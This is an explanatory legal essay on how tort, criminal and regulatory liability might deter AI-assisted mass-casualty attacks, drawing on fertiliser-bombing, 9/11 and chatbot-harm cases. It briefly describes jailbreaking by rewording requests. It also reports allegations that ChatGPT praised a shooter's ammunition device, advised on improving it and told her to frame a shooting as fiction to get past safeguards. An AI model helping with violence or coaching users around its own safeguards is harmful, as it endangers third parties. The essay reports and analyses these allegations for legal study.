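# Liability and Deterrence for Catastrophic Misuse of AI

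## How could liability or punishment prevent an AI-assisted attack?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person, a group or a state, to help cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Concern about it has grown with foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The knowledge that makes such a model useful to a vaccine researcher or a network engineer could also help someone spread a disease or shut down a power grid. Companies try to prevent this by technical means, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests. Courts can also imprison the attacker, and can order a company whose carelessness made the attack possible to compensate the victims. Most of these legal consequences come after the harm, so they prevent an attack only if somebody expects them and acts differently as a result.

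### One attack, and everyone the law could reach

Suppose a man with a grievance decides to poison a crowd. He lacks the training, so he subscribes to an AI research assistant. A small software company sells the assistant, which runs on a model rented from its developer, a much larger company. The assistant refuses his first requests, and he rewords them until it helps, a trick users call jailbreaking. A friend who knows the plan lends him money and a garage, and the attack kills four hundred people.

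The attacker faces prosecution for murder and probably for terrorism offences. If the police find him early enough, he faces charges for attempt or conspiracy instead. Criminal law can stop his attack only at that stage, because prosecuting him afterwards can at most discourage other attackers. The families of the dead could also sue him, but he is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning he has no money worth pursuing.

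A friend who knowingly helped an attacker would stand trial as an accomplice, and a company can also be prosecuted for knowingly helping. In 2022, the French cement group Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist organisations, including ISIS. The plea led to a $780 million penalty, as Huang recounts in a University of Chicago dissertation.

Proving that the software company or the developer had that sort of knowledge would be hard. They are mainly exposed to civil suits, which the families might file within months but which might take years to finish. Which of the two should pay depends a good deal on who was careless. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a university that negligently retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may properly be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer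 should not be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. If the software company in the poisoning case had switched off the developer's filters, the same reasoning would favor holding the software company liable.

Regulators can intervene earliest, by imposing requirements on developers before anyone plans an attack. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against this kind of misuse.

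The legal consequences of an AI-assisted attack can come from civil law, criminal law or regulation. In a civil case, a private person claims money and must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. American prosecutors can also charge a company with crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey by the Harvard law professor Kraakman (1998), reports that critics doubt corporate criminal liability adds much to civil liability, partly because a company can't be imprisoned. Regulation sets duties in advance, and a regulator can penalise a company for breaking them even when nobody gets hurt.

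Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of AI development in the United States "anemic". For now, the country relies mostly on tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs, which applies without a new statute. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American law exempts software from tort law. Section 230, which technology companies often invoke, protects website owners from liability for what other people post, but it does not cover software in general.

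### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's reading of existing law, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The families would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the deaths. They would not need to have been customers, because a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare explains.

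Following industry practice is a weak defence in an American court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. English law is more lenient towards professionals. Under the *Bolam* case, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts. A developer whose competitors all skip a certain safety test might therefore have a stronger defence in England than in the United States, if English judges treated developers as professionals.

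Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the defendant was careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and someone who sets off dynamite nearby. Each must pay for any injuries that result, however careful they were, because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous even when done carefully. Weil sees the development of frontier AI in much the same way. Under such a rule, the families would have to show only that the model contributed to the deaths in a way the rule covers. It is difficult to decide how far the rule should reach. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses the lessons to break into a crypto wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should owe the victim anything merely for releasing a model that teaches well. American courts have also generally applied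 this form of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

Product liability, the set of rules for makers of defective products, falls somewhere between the two. If one bottle out of a million leaves the factory cracked, the maker pays without any inquiry into fault. But if the complaint is about the design of every bottle, courts often weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence inquiry. Every copy of a model is the same, so the families would be complaining about design. One principle that would help them, restated in *Operational Agency* (2026), is that a manufacturer must design against misuse it can reasonably foresee. But no state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product. Product liability also generally requires a sale or commercial distribution, so it would probably not help if the attacker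 had stolen the model, though a negligence claim over the developer's poor security still could.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test comes from the sinking of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, in January 1944. It broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines, and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak.

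Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. His opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) reduced the owner's duty to three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks loose, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

All of these vary with the circumstances. A coming storm raises P, as does a crowded harbour where tugs often move the barges. Because the harbour was busy in wartime and the January days were short, Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

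Suppose a developer could screen requests for signs of weapons work for $20 million a year. Without screening, there would be a 1% chance each year that someone uses the model in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Screening would cut that chance to 0.5%.

- Expected loss without screening: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year
- Expected loss with screening: 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year

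Screening costs $20 million and reduces the expected loss by $50 million, so a developer that omits it is negligent. The test compares the cost of screening with that $50 million reduction, not with the full $100 million expected loss. Otherwise, it would require a $70 million safeguard that achieved only the same reduction. Hand's opinion does not explicitly draw this distinction, and Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test he used differs somewhat from the one economists now attach to his name.

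Given the same figures, a developer has reason to screen under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that screens spends $20 million and owes nothing if an attack happens anyway, while one that refuses faces $100 million a year in expected damages. Under strict liability, the developer that screens also faces the remaining $50 million in expected damages, but its total of $70 million is still less than $100 million. Because it would have to pay for harm that screening doesn't prevent, it might withhold the model or sell it to fewer people. Whether that would be good depends on how much the public gains from the model.

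This result is fairly sensitive to P. Screening is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the chance were a tenth as large, falling from 0.1% to 0.05%, the saving would be $5 million and the developer could reasonably decline to screen. A harbour court could draw on years of accidents with drifting barges, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted massacres from which to tell 1% from 0.1%. B is also hard to estimate, because a filter that stops poisoners will also turn away some toxicologists. If honest users lost $40 million worth of help a year, and a court counted that loss, B would rise to $60 million and screening would no longer be worth its cost. Ramakrishnan regards the ability to take such benefits into account as a major advantage of negligence over strict liability.

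### Threatening the attacker

The older way to prevent crime is to make people fear punishment. Huang summarises the standard economic account of this, which Gary Becker gave in 1968. An offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. For a one-year sentence, the expected punishment is six months if the chance of detection is 50%, and nine months if it is 75%. Speed matters too, because an offender who cares less about the distant future will give little weight to a penalty that is ten years away.

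Becker's arithmetic suggests that a state can deter crime cheaply by setting enormous fines and catching few people, since fines cost it little and detectives cost a lot. Huang writes that this fails because many offenders cannot pay, prison is expensive, and a state that uses its harshest penalty on lesser crimes has nothing left to deter worse ones. Mass murder already carries the harshest penalties, and a legislature can add very little to a life sentence, so any further deterrence must come mostly from catching attackers more reliably and sooner.

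Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. The Atlantic Council contrasts it with deterrence by denial, which means persuading an adversary that the attempt will fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, likens denial to securing a car with cameras and anti-theft devices, and adds that thieves then become more likely to try an easier car. Similarly, a model that reliably refuses to help with a poisoning may discourage the attacker or may lead him to try another model.

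### Making the developer a gatekeeper

Liability can prevent an attack by putting pressure on the AI developer. The developer deals with the attacker before the police have heard of him, and it has lawyers, as well as assets and a reputation to lose. Even if no penalty deters the attacker, the threat of damages may persuade the developer to block him.

Kraakman (1986) named this strategy gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers*. This liability falls on private parties who did not commit the wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Gatekeepers act mainly by withholding goods or services, as AI developers already do. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some queries to a less capable model, and OpenAI lets users verify their identity to gain access for high-risk cybersecurity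 work.

Banking is an example of this strategy backed by penalties. Huang cites an $85 million fine on HSBC for inadequately monitoring money laundering and terrorist financing, a charge that did not require intent to help terrorists. According to Kierans and colleagues, a closer parallel is nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its own security was inadequate.

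Huang draws three conditions for a good gatekeeper from Kraakman's work: it can stop the misconduct, it can do so at lower cost than the police, and it has its own reason to try. A developer that runs its model on its own servers arguably meets all three, since it can see the requests, close the account and avoid a scandal by doing so. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has no account to close, so its only real chance to act as a gatekeeper is when it decides whether to publish the model. In a later survey, Kraakman adds that when wrongdoers act on purpose, whether gatekeeping works depends largely on how easily they can avoid an honest gatekeeper and go to a laxer one.

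Fear of liability also leads gatekeepers to shut out honest people. Some banks left Caribbean countries to reduce their exposure to money laundering. Partly for such reasons, gatekeeper liability is harder to justify than it looks. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it is justified only where adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that this depends on many conditions that are difficult to establish.

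Lawmakers also cannot set the threat to offenders independently of the threat to gatekeepers. Huang shows that if the state raises sentences while catching fewer offenders, gatekeepers who are supposed to block wrongdoing have less reason to do so, because fewer of their failures are discovered. A mass poisoning would be noticed, but investigators might never learn which model had helped, and then the developer would likewise have nothing to fear.

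### What each route takes for granted

The threat of punishment can deter attackers only if they weigh consequences, think capture is likely enough to matter, and care about being punished. Someone who expects to die in the attack does not meet these conditions. How many ideologically driven attackers are like this is an empirical question.

Gatekeeping shifts the burden to the developer, who must be able to foresee the misuse, prevent it and pay for the harm. Misuse is harder to foresee for a general-purpose model than for, say, software that drives a car, because people can misuse the model in many more ways. Liability may even discourage developers from looking for risks. *Operational Agency* would treat a developer as knowing of any risk that its internal assessments found, and Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to investigate or disclose such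 risks. He concludes that liability after the fact needs to be combined with advance regulation.

Prevention depends on safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to break them. After a jailbreak, the developer may argue that the user's trickery, rather than its own conduct, caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would then have to prove who the user was, that the user did jailbreak the model, and possibly that its safeguards had been sufficient. On that last point, the court would again have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A company also has less reason to buy a safeguard if it would go bankrupt long before paying the full damages. The $20 million safeguard looked like a bargain only because the developer stood to lose $10 billion.

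## Can victims sue an AI developer for an attack its user carried out?

Victims can sue, and dozens have done so since a teenager who used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Whether they can win is still open. To win a negligence case, an American plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both a factual and a "proximate" cause of the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A judge can dismiss the case before either side has gathered evidence if the plaintiff's allegations, even if true, would not establish every element. Most of the leading cases on companies and terrorist attacks are rulings at this stage, so they deal almost entirely with what plaintiffs alleged rather than what they could prove.

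### The elements of a claim

A company generally owes care to the people it foreseeably endangers, but it ordinarily has no duty to anticipate and prevent a third party's crime. Chief Judge Russell of the federal district court in western Oklahoma started from that rule in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), a suit over the Oklahoma City bombing. Oklahoma law recognised two exceptions. A defendant may have a special responsibility towards the victim, as an innkeeper has towards a guest, or its own act may have exposed the victim to a recognisably high risk of crime. Families of people poisoned in a crowd have no earlier relationship with an AI developer, so they would have to use the second exception and argue that the developer created the risk by releasing the model or by letting it answer the attacker.

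On breach, Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. A developer's own safety tests would also be evidence, since a company can't easily claim it didn't know about a risk it has measured. But proof of carelessness doesn't establish a duty. The Oklahoma plaintiffs used Learned Hand's comparison of burden and expected loss to argue that the manufacturer owed them a duty, and Russell answered that courts use it mainly to decide whether a defendant who already owed a duty was careless. If a court finds no duty, a jury may therefore never consider whether the developer should have adopted a cheap safeguard that would have saved hundreds of lives.

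Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Proximate cause is a limit that judges put on liability for reasons of fairness and policy, even where the factual link is clear. New York's highest court once admitted that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point".

Damage is easy to show after a massacre but harder to show after a cyberattack, because negligence law often gives nothing for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost income but suffered no property damage when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. A shop that closes for a week because an AI-assisted attack cut off its power could face the same objection.

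### When the attacker's crime relieves the company

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the Oklahoma test that Russell applied, the later act must be independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. The defense fails if any one of these conditions is not met. An act is independent if the defendant's conduct did not invite it and it was not an ordinary response to that conduct.

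Many judges take their rules from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 448, a crime is normally a superseding cause, unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for crime and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct negligent, so a caretaker hired to lock a door can be liable for a burglary if he leaves it unlocked.

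Section 449 seems to fit AI safeguards well, because a developer screens requests for weapons work precisely in case someone wants a weapon. But it helps victims only if the court first accepts that the developer had a duty to screen, and the plaintiffs in the bombing cases never established a comparable duty.

Negligent entrustment is a narrower route. Under section 390, a person is liable for supplying a thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously, as when a man lends his car to a friend he knows to be a reckless driver. Liability depends on knowledge of the particular person. A developer with millions of subscribers has no such knowledge about most of them, but may have some about a user whose conversations alarmed its staff. Courts also developed the rule for physical objects and might refuse to extend it to an online service.

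### The fertiliser cases

On 26 February 1993, terrorists detonated a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center and killed six people. They had made it from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the companies that had allegedly made the ammonium nitrate and the urea, both ordinary fertilisers.

Its complaint made a strong case for breach of duty. In 1968 an inventor had patented a way to make ammonium nitrate non-detonable by adding five to ten per cent of another fertiliser, at nominal cost. Anyone had been free to use the method since 1985. Several European countries already restricted the explosive form, and protesters had used ammonium nitrate to bomb a University of Wisconsin building in 1970.

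The manufacturers still won without a trial. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the companies owed no duty and that their conduct was not a proximate cause of the bombing. The fertiliser was harmless as sold, and the terrorists made it dangerous by mixing it with other chemicals after it had left the manufacturers' control. New Jersey law covered foreseeable misuse, but foreseeability depended on the general experience of the industry, not on what a particular manufacturer knew. The court thought a few bombings over thirty years made another only a remote possibility.

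New York law was even less favorable to plaintiffs. The court cited a case in which a poisoner had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to design against tampering, even though someone had tampered with the same product in the same way four years earlier.

The Oklahoma City plaintiffs tried to show that ICI knew more. They alleged that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate mislabelled as fertiliser. They also alleged that two of its employees had helped to run an industry symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker warned, "You could have a 20-ton lorry load and drive it into a town." Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen that some terrorist might use ammonium nitrate somewhere in the United States, but that wasn't enough. The bombers had bought the product under an alias from a farmers' cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, whose typical customer was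 a farmer, and ICI had no reason to suspect them. The Tenth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 1998.

Both decisions rested largely on the unforeseeability of the crime, which Judge Hoeveler called "a slender and temporal reed". He agreed with the result in the World Trade Center case but warned that experience might in time create new duties for manufacturers.

### Hijacked aircraft

Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York reached the opposite conclusion about a much larger attack in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). Victims and their families had sued the airlines, airport security companies, the Port Authority and Boeing. CBS News reported that the defendants argued they had no duty to guard against suicidal crashes into the towers, but Hellerstein refused to dismiss the cases. According to AP's *Judge Allows 9/11 Suits Against Airlines*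 (2003), he called the hijacking and crashing of an airliner a "foreseeable risk" and stressed that the aviation companies controlled who and what came aboard. On the evidence he had seen, he also rejected Boeing's argument that the terrorists' seizure of the cockpit freed it from liability for the design of the doors.

The ruling let the suits continue but did not establish that anyone had been careless. The families who pursued them eventually settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines' screening had been negligent. Hellerstein later set a limit, holding that United Airlines owed no duty to the owners and insurers of 7 World Trade Center, a third building destroyed by debris from one of the towers. As Steptoe recounts, Hellerstein relied on a warning about "potentially limitless liability" from *Hamilton v. Beretta*, in which New York's highest court protected handgun makers from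 suits over shootings.

These cases differ largely in how broadly the judge described the event. No one had flown hijacked airliners into skyscrapers before 2001, but hijackings were familiar and a hijacked plane may well crash. Hellerstein asked whether that general danger was foreseeable. The Tenth Circuit asked whether ICI could foresee that someone would use its fertiliser "to blow up the Murrah Building", and almost any crime looks unforeseeable when described so exactly.

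### From fertiliser to a model that answers back

A developer that runs its model on its own servers is closer to the airline than to the fertiliser maker, because it can refuse the attacker when he asks for help. ICI couldn't, because it sold to a distributor, which sold to a cooperative, which sold to a man using an alias. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it has no more control over who uses the model than ICI had over who ended up with its fertiliser.

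The raw-material argument is also somewhat weaker here. A bomber has to process fertiliser before it will explode, but a model's correct instructions for making a nerve agent are already dangerous when the user receives them. A developer could reply that the attacker still has to find the chemicals and make the agent. Its reply would be stronger if the attacker had downloaded the model and trained away its refusals, because New York courts have protected a manufacturer whose customer removed a machine's safety guards, however foreseeable the removal was.

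Tests for dangerous capabilities affect foreseeability most. When several leading developers test whether their models can help with weapons, the danger starts to look like part of the industry's general experience. It would be odd for a company to measure a risk and then tell a court that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. Still, a test shows only that a model could help an attacker, and Russell required more than a known possibility. The fertiliser plaintiffs lost even though they could point to real bombings. Victims of the first AI-assisted massacre might have only test results to cite, without the earlier attack that later victims could point to.

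A model's conversation with an attacker may also matter because it can encourage him, which a sack of fertiliser cannot do. If a model praised an attacker's plan and suggested improvements, victims could argue that the crime was not independent of the developer's product. A bare factual answer would support that argument much less. On the whole, the fertiliser bombing cases protect a developer that had no warning about the user and whose model gave him general information. They give weaker protection to a company that had detected a user's plans and kept serving him.

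### Proving that the model made the difference

Even if the court finds a duty and the jury finds carelessness, the families must still show that the attack would probably have failed or never happened if the developer had been careful. The attacker might have found the same instructions in a textbook or asked a competitor's model. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning against the Port Authority's claim that manufacturers should have warned their distributors. The terrorists were so determined, it reasoned, that it could not presume a warning would have stopped them.

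The best experimental evidence on this point is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks together modelled a way of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

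If ten out of a hundred novices would succeed without AI and fourteen with it, only four of the fourteen successes are due to the model. The chance that any one successful novice needed it is

(1.4 − 1) / 1.4 ≈ 29%.

The model would have to more than double the success rate to pass the 50% that the civil standard of proof requires. American courts have often looked for such a doubling in suits over toxic chemicals, where the plaintiff has little evidence besides statistics. The upper end of the trial's range would give about 62%, which is enough, but the lower end would mean that AI made success less likely. Today's models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so a developer sued over a current one could not rely heavily on the result.

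Victims of an AI-assisted attack may have evidence of how the model helped that particular attacker, which is better than an average across users. Chat records can show that the attacker was stuck on a step for weeks and got past it an hour after the model explained it. Access to these records is therefore important, and the developer usually holds them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the records may not exist.

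### Helping a criminal knowingly

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these problems by arguing that the developer aided and abetted the attack, but the US Supreme Court has made such claims difficult. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reasoning that aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong and that the platforms had treated the terrorists like any other users. Their recommendation algorithms matched content to users regardless of what it was.

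In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the justices were again unanimous. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers working for the drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico's suit had to fit an exception for companies that knowingly broke the law, including by helping others break it. The Court held that the exception did not apply because Mexico had alleged only that the manufacturers were indifferent to illegal sales, and had not tied them to any particular ones.

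A model does more for its user than a feed does, because it answers the user's particular question. But liability depends on the company's knowledge and intent, and usually no employee has read the exchange. Even if an employee read it and did nothing, that might be only the kind of passivity that the Court excused in *Taamneh*. The Court left room for liability when a business provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself amount to aiding the attack. A developer that gave a known extremist group special access to a model with its safeguards removed would be an obvious candidate.

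Both decisions interpreted federal statutes, and neither prevents a state from imposing liability for ordinary carelessness. The statute that protects gun makers doesn't cover AI companies.

### Could AI development count as abnormally dangerous?

If a court treated AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, the developer would be strictly liable and the families would not have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and how valuable it is to the community. The severity of the harm favors strict liability for frontier AI, at least in the scenarios that worry its critics. Whether the activity is common depends largely on how a court defines it, because only a handful of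 companies train the most advanced models but using them is common.

Deliberate misuse fits the doctrine less well than accidents do. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a highly significant risk that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and a user who poisons someone is not exercising reasonable care. If everyone did, including users, most of the danger from misuse would disappear, leaving the danger of an AI system going wrong by itself.

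One precedent, however, favors victims. In 1973, thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide a burglary, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the company that ran the store strictly liable. The court refused to treat the thieves' crime as a superseding cause, because the risk of an explosion was what made storing explosives so dangerous. A developer whose model was stolen would be in a roughly similar position if a court agreed that keeping such a model was like storing explosives. If the developer had sold the model to the public, it could repeat ICI's argument in Oklahoma that strict liability applies to those who use explosives, not those who make or distribute them.

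### The suits over shootings

The Tumbler Ridge cases involve far fewer deaths than a catastrophic attack would, but they raise the same questions about duty and foreseeability. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm for the victims, filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April, with claims including negligence, product liability and aiding and abetting. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that students and school staff filed another 30 in September. The province of British Columbia has also sued.

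OpenAI has admitted that it banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, that she opened another, and that it did not tell the police about the banned one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not done so. The province also alleged in court, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, that staff had flagged the conversations as dangerous and recommended notifying the police, and that the company's leadership refused. No court has found these allegations to be true.

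The content of the conversations is also in dispute. *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. The magazine also reported that the chatbot told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat records to be released on 8 December, except for exchanges about explosives and other weapons. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

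The ban is the clearest difference between these cases and the Oklahoma one. ICI had no reason to suspect the men who bought its fertiliser, while OpenAI had identified this user and judged her conversations serious enough to close her account. The plaintiffs still have to show that the conversations pointed to real violence, and that a call to the police or a better barrier against new accounts would probably have prevented the attack. Their claim may be stronger for the second account if the records show that the model actively helped her there, because OpenAI would then have to defend what its product did as well as its failure to warn others.

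In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Moving them there would probably reduce what the plaintiffs could win, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. In November, the company added a free-speech defence (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

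A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Suits over the shooting against OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in Tallahassee include Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. Florida's attorney general sued separately in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn of its dangers. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes that suit as the first by a state against the company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' best fact is that OpenAI had flagged the attacker beforehand. Unless the Florida State victims can show the same about their gunman, they would have to persuade a court that the company should have built a system able to recognise the danger from the conversation alone.

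## Is an AI model a product, and can misuse make it a defective one?

Product liability deals with complaints about design, such as the argument that OpenAI should have built a system able to recognise a dangerous conversation. American trial courts have begun to let design claims against chatbots go forward, but none of the rulings described below decides whether a model is defective because a criminal got past its safeguards.

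### Why the label matters

American courts apply strict product liability to goods, but people harmed by a service generally have to prove negligence. If a model counts as a product, the families in the poisoning case can focus on the condition of the model rather than the company's conduct. They also don't need to have bought anything. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. But the families could still lose, since fertiliser is a product and its manufacturers won both bombing cases.

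American law usually defines a product as commercially distributed tangible personal property. Electricity can also qualify because people distribute and use it much like goods. Courts have mostly refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product. A model that explains how to make a poison delivers words, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also a tool that people use for particular tasks.

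### The rulings so far

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which arose from the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. He had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters, and he shot himself in February 2024 moments after exchanging messages with one. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, but it did not decide at that stage whether the app was defective or caused the death.

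The court held that the app was a product insofar as her claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions within it. She objected both to what the chatbots said about sex and suicide and to the app's design, including its lack of age checks and reporting tools and the way its characters mimicked human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. It also found that she had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control that risk.

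This distinction would be difficult to apply to the poisoning. A complaint from the families that the model's instructions were dangerous would be about ideas, while a complaint that the service never checked who its users were would be about design. A complaint about weak refusals is harder to classify, because engineers build refusals as a feature, but their purpose is to control what the model says.

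AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* notes that the ruling also let the mother pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component, the underlying language model. A similar argument could extend liability to the developer in the poisoning case, whose model ran inside another company's research assistant.

*Garcia* ended without a ruling from an appeals court, so the decision binds no other court. The judge declined in July 2025 to send the question to an appeals court early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the parties settled in early 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

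*Raine v. OpenAI* is at an even earlier stage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. On 3 February 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined their suit with others against OpenAI and put challenges to the complaints on hold, so nobody has ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). There were about two dozen such suits by July, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected at least fifty.

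Some of the 2026 cases involve a user who harmed someone else, which brings them closer to catastrophic misuse. One arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fed, killed his mother and himself. The April ruling that Courthouse News describes dealt only with whether a federal court should give way to a parallel state case. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her, and she pleads design defect, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended, but did not decide whether the product was defective. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not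 have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

Legislators could settle the question of product status themselves, and one bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would do so.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. The test suits their case fairly well because their son was both the consumer and the victim.

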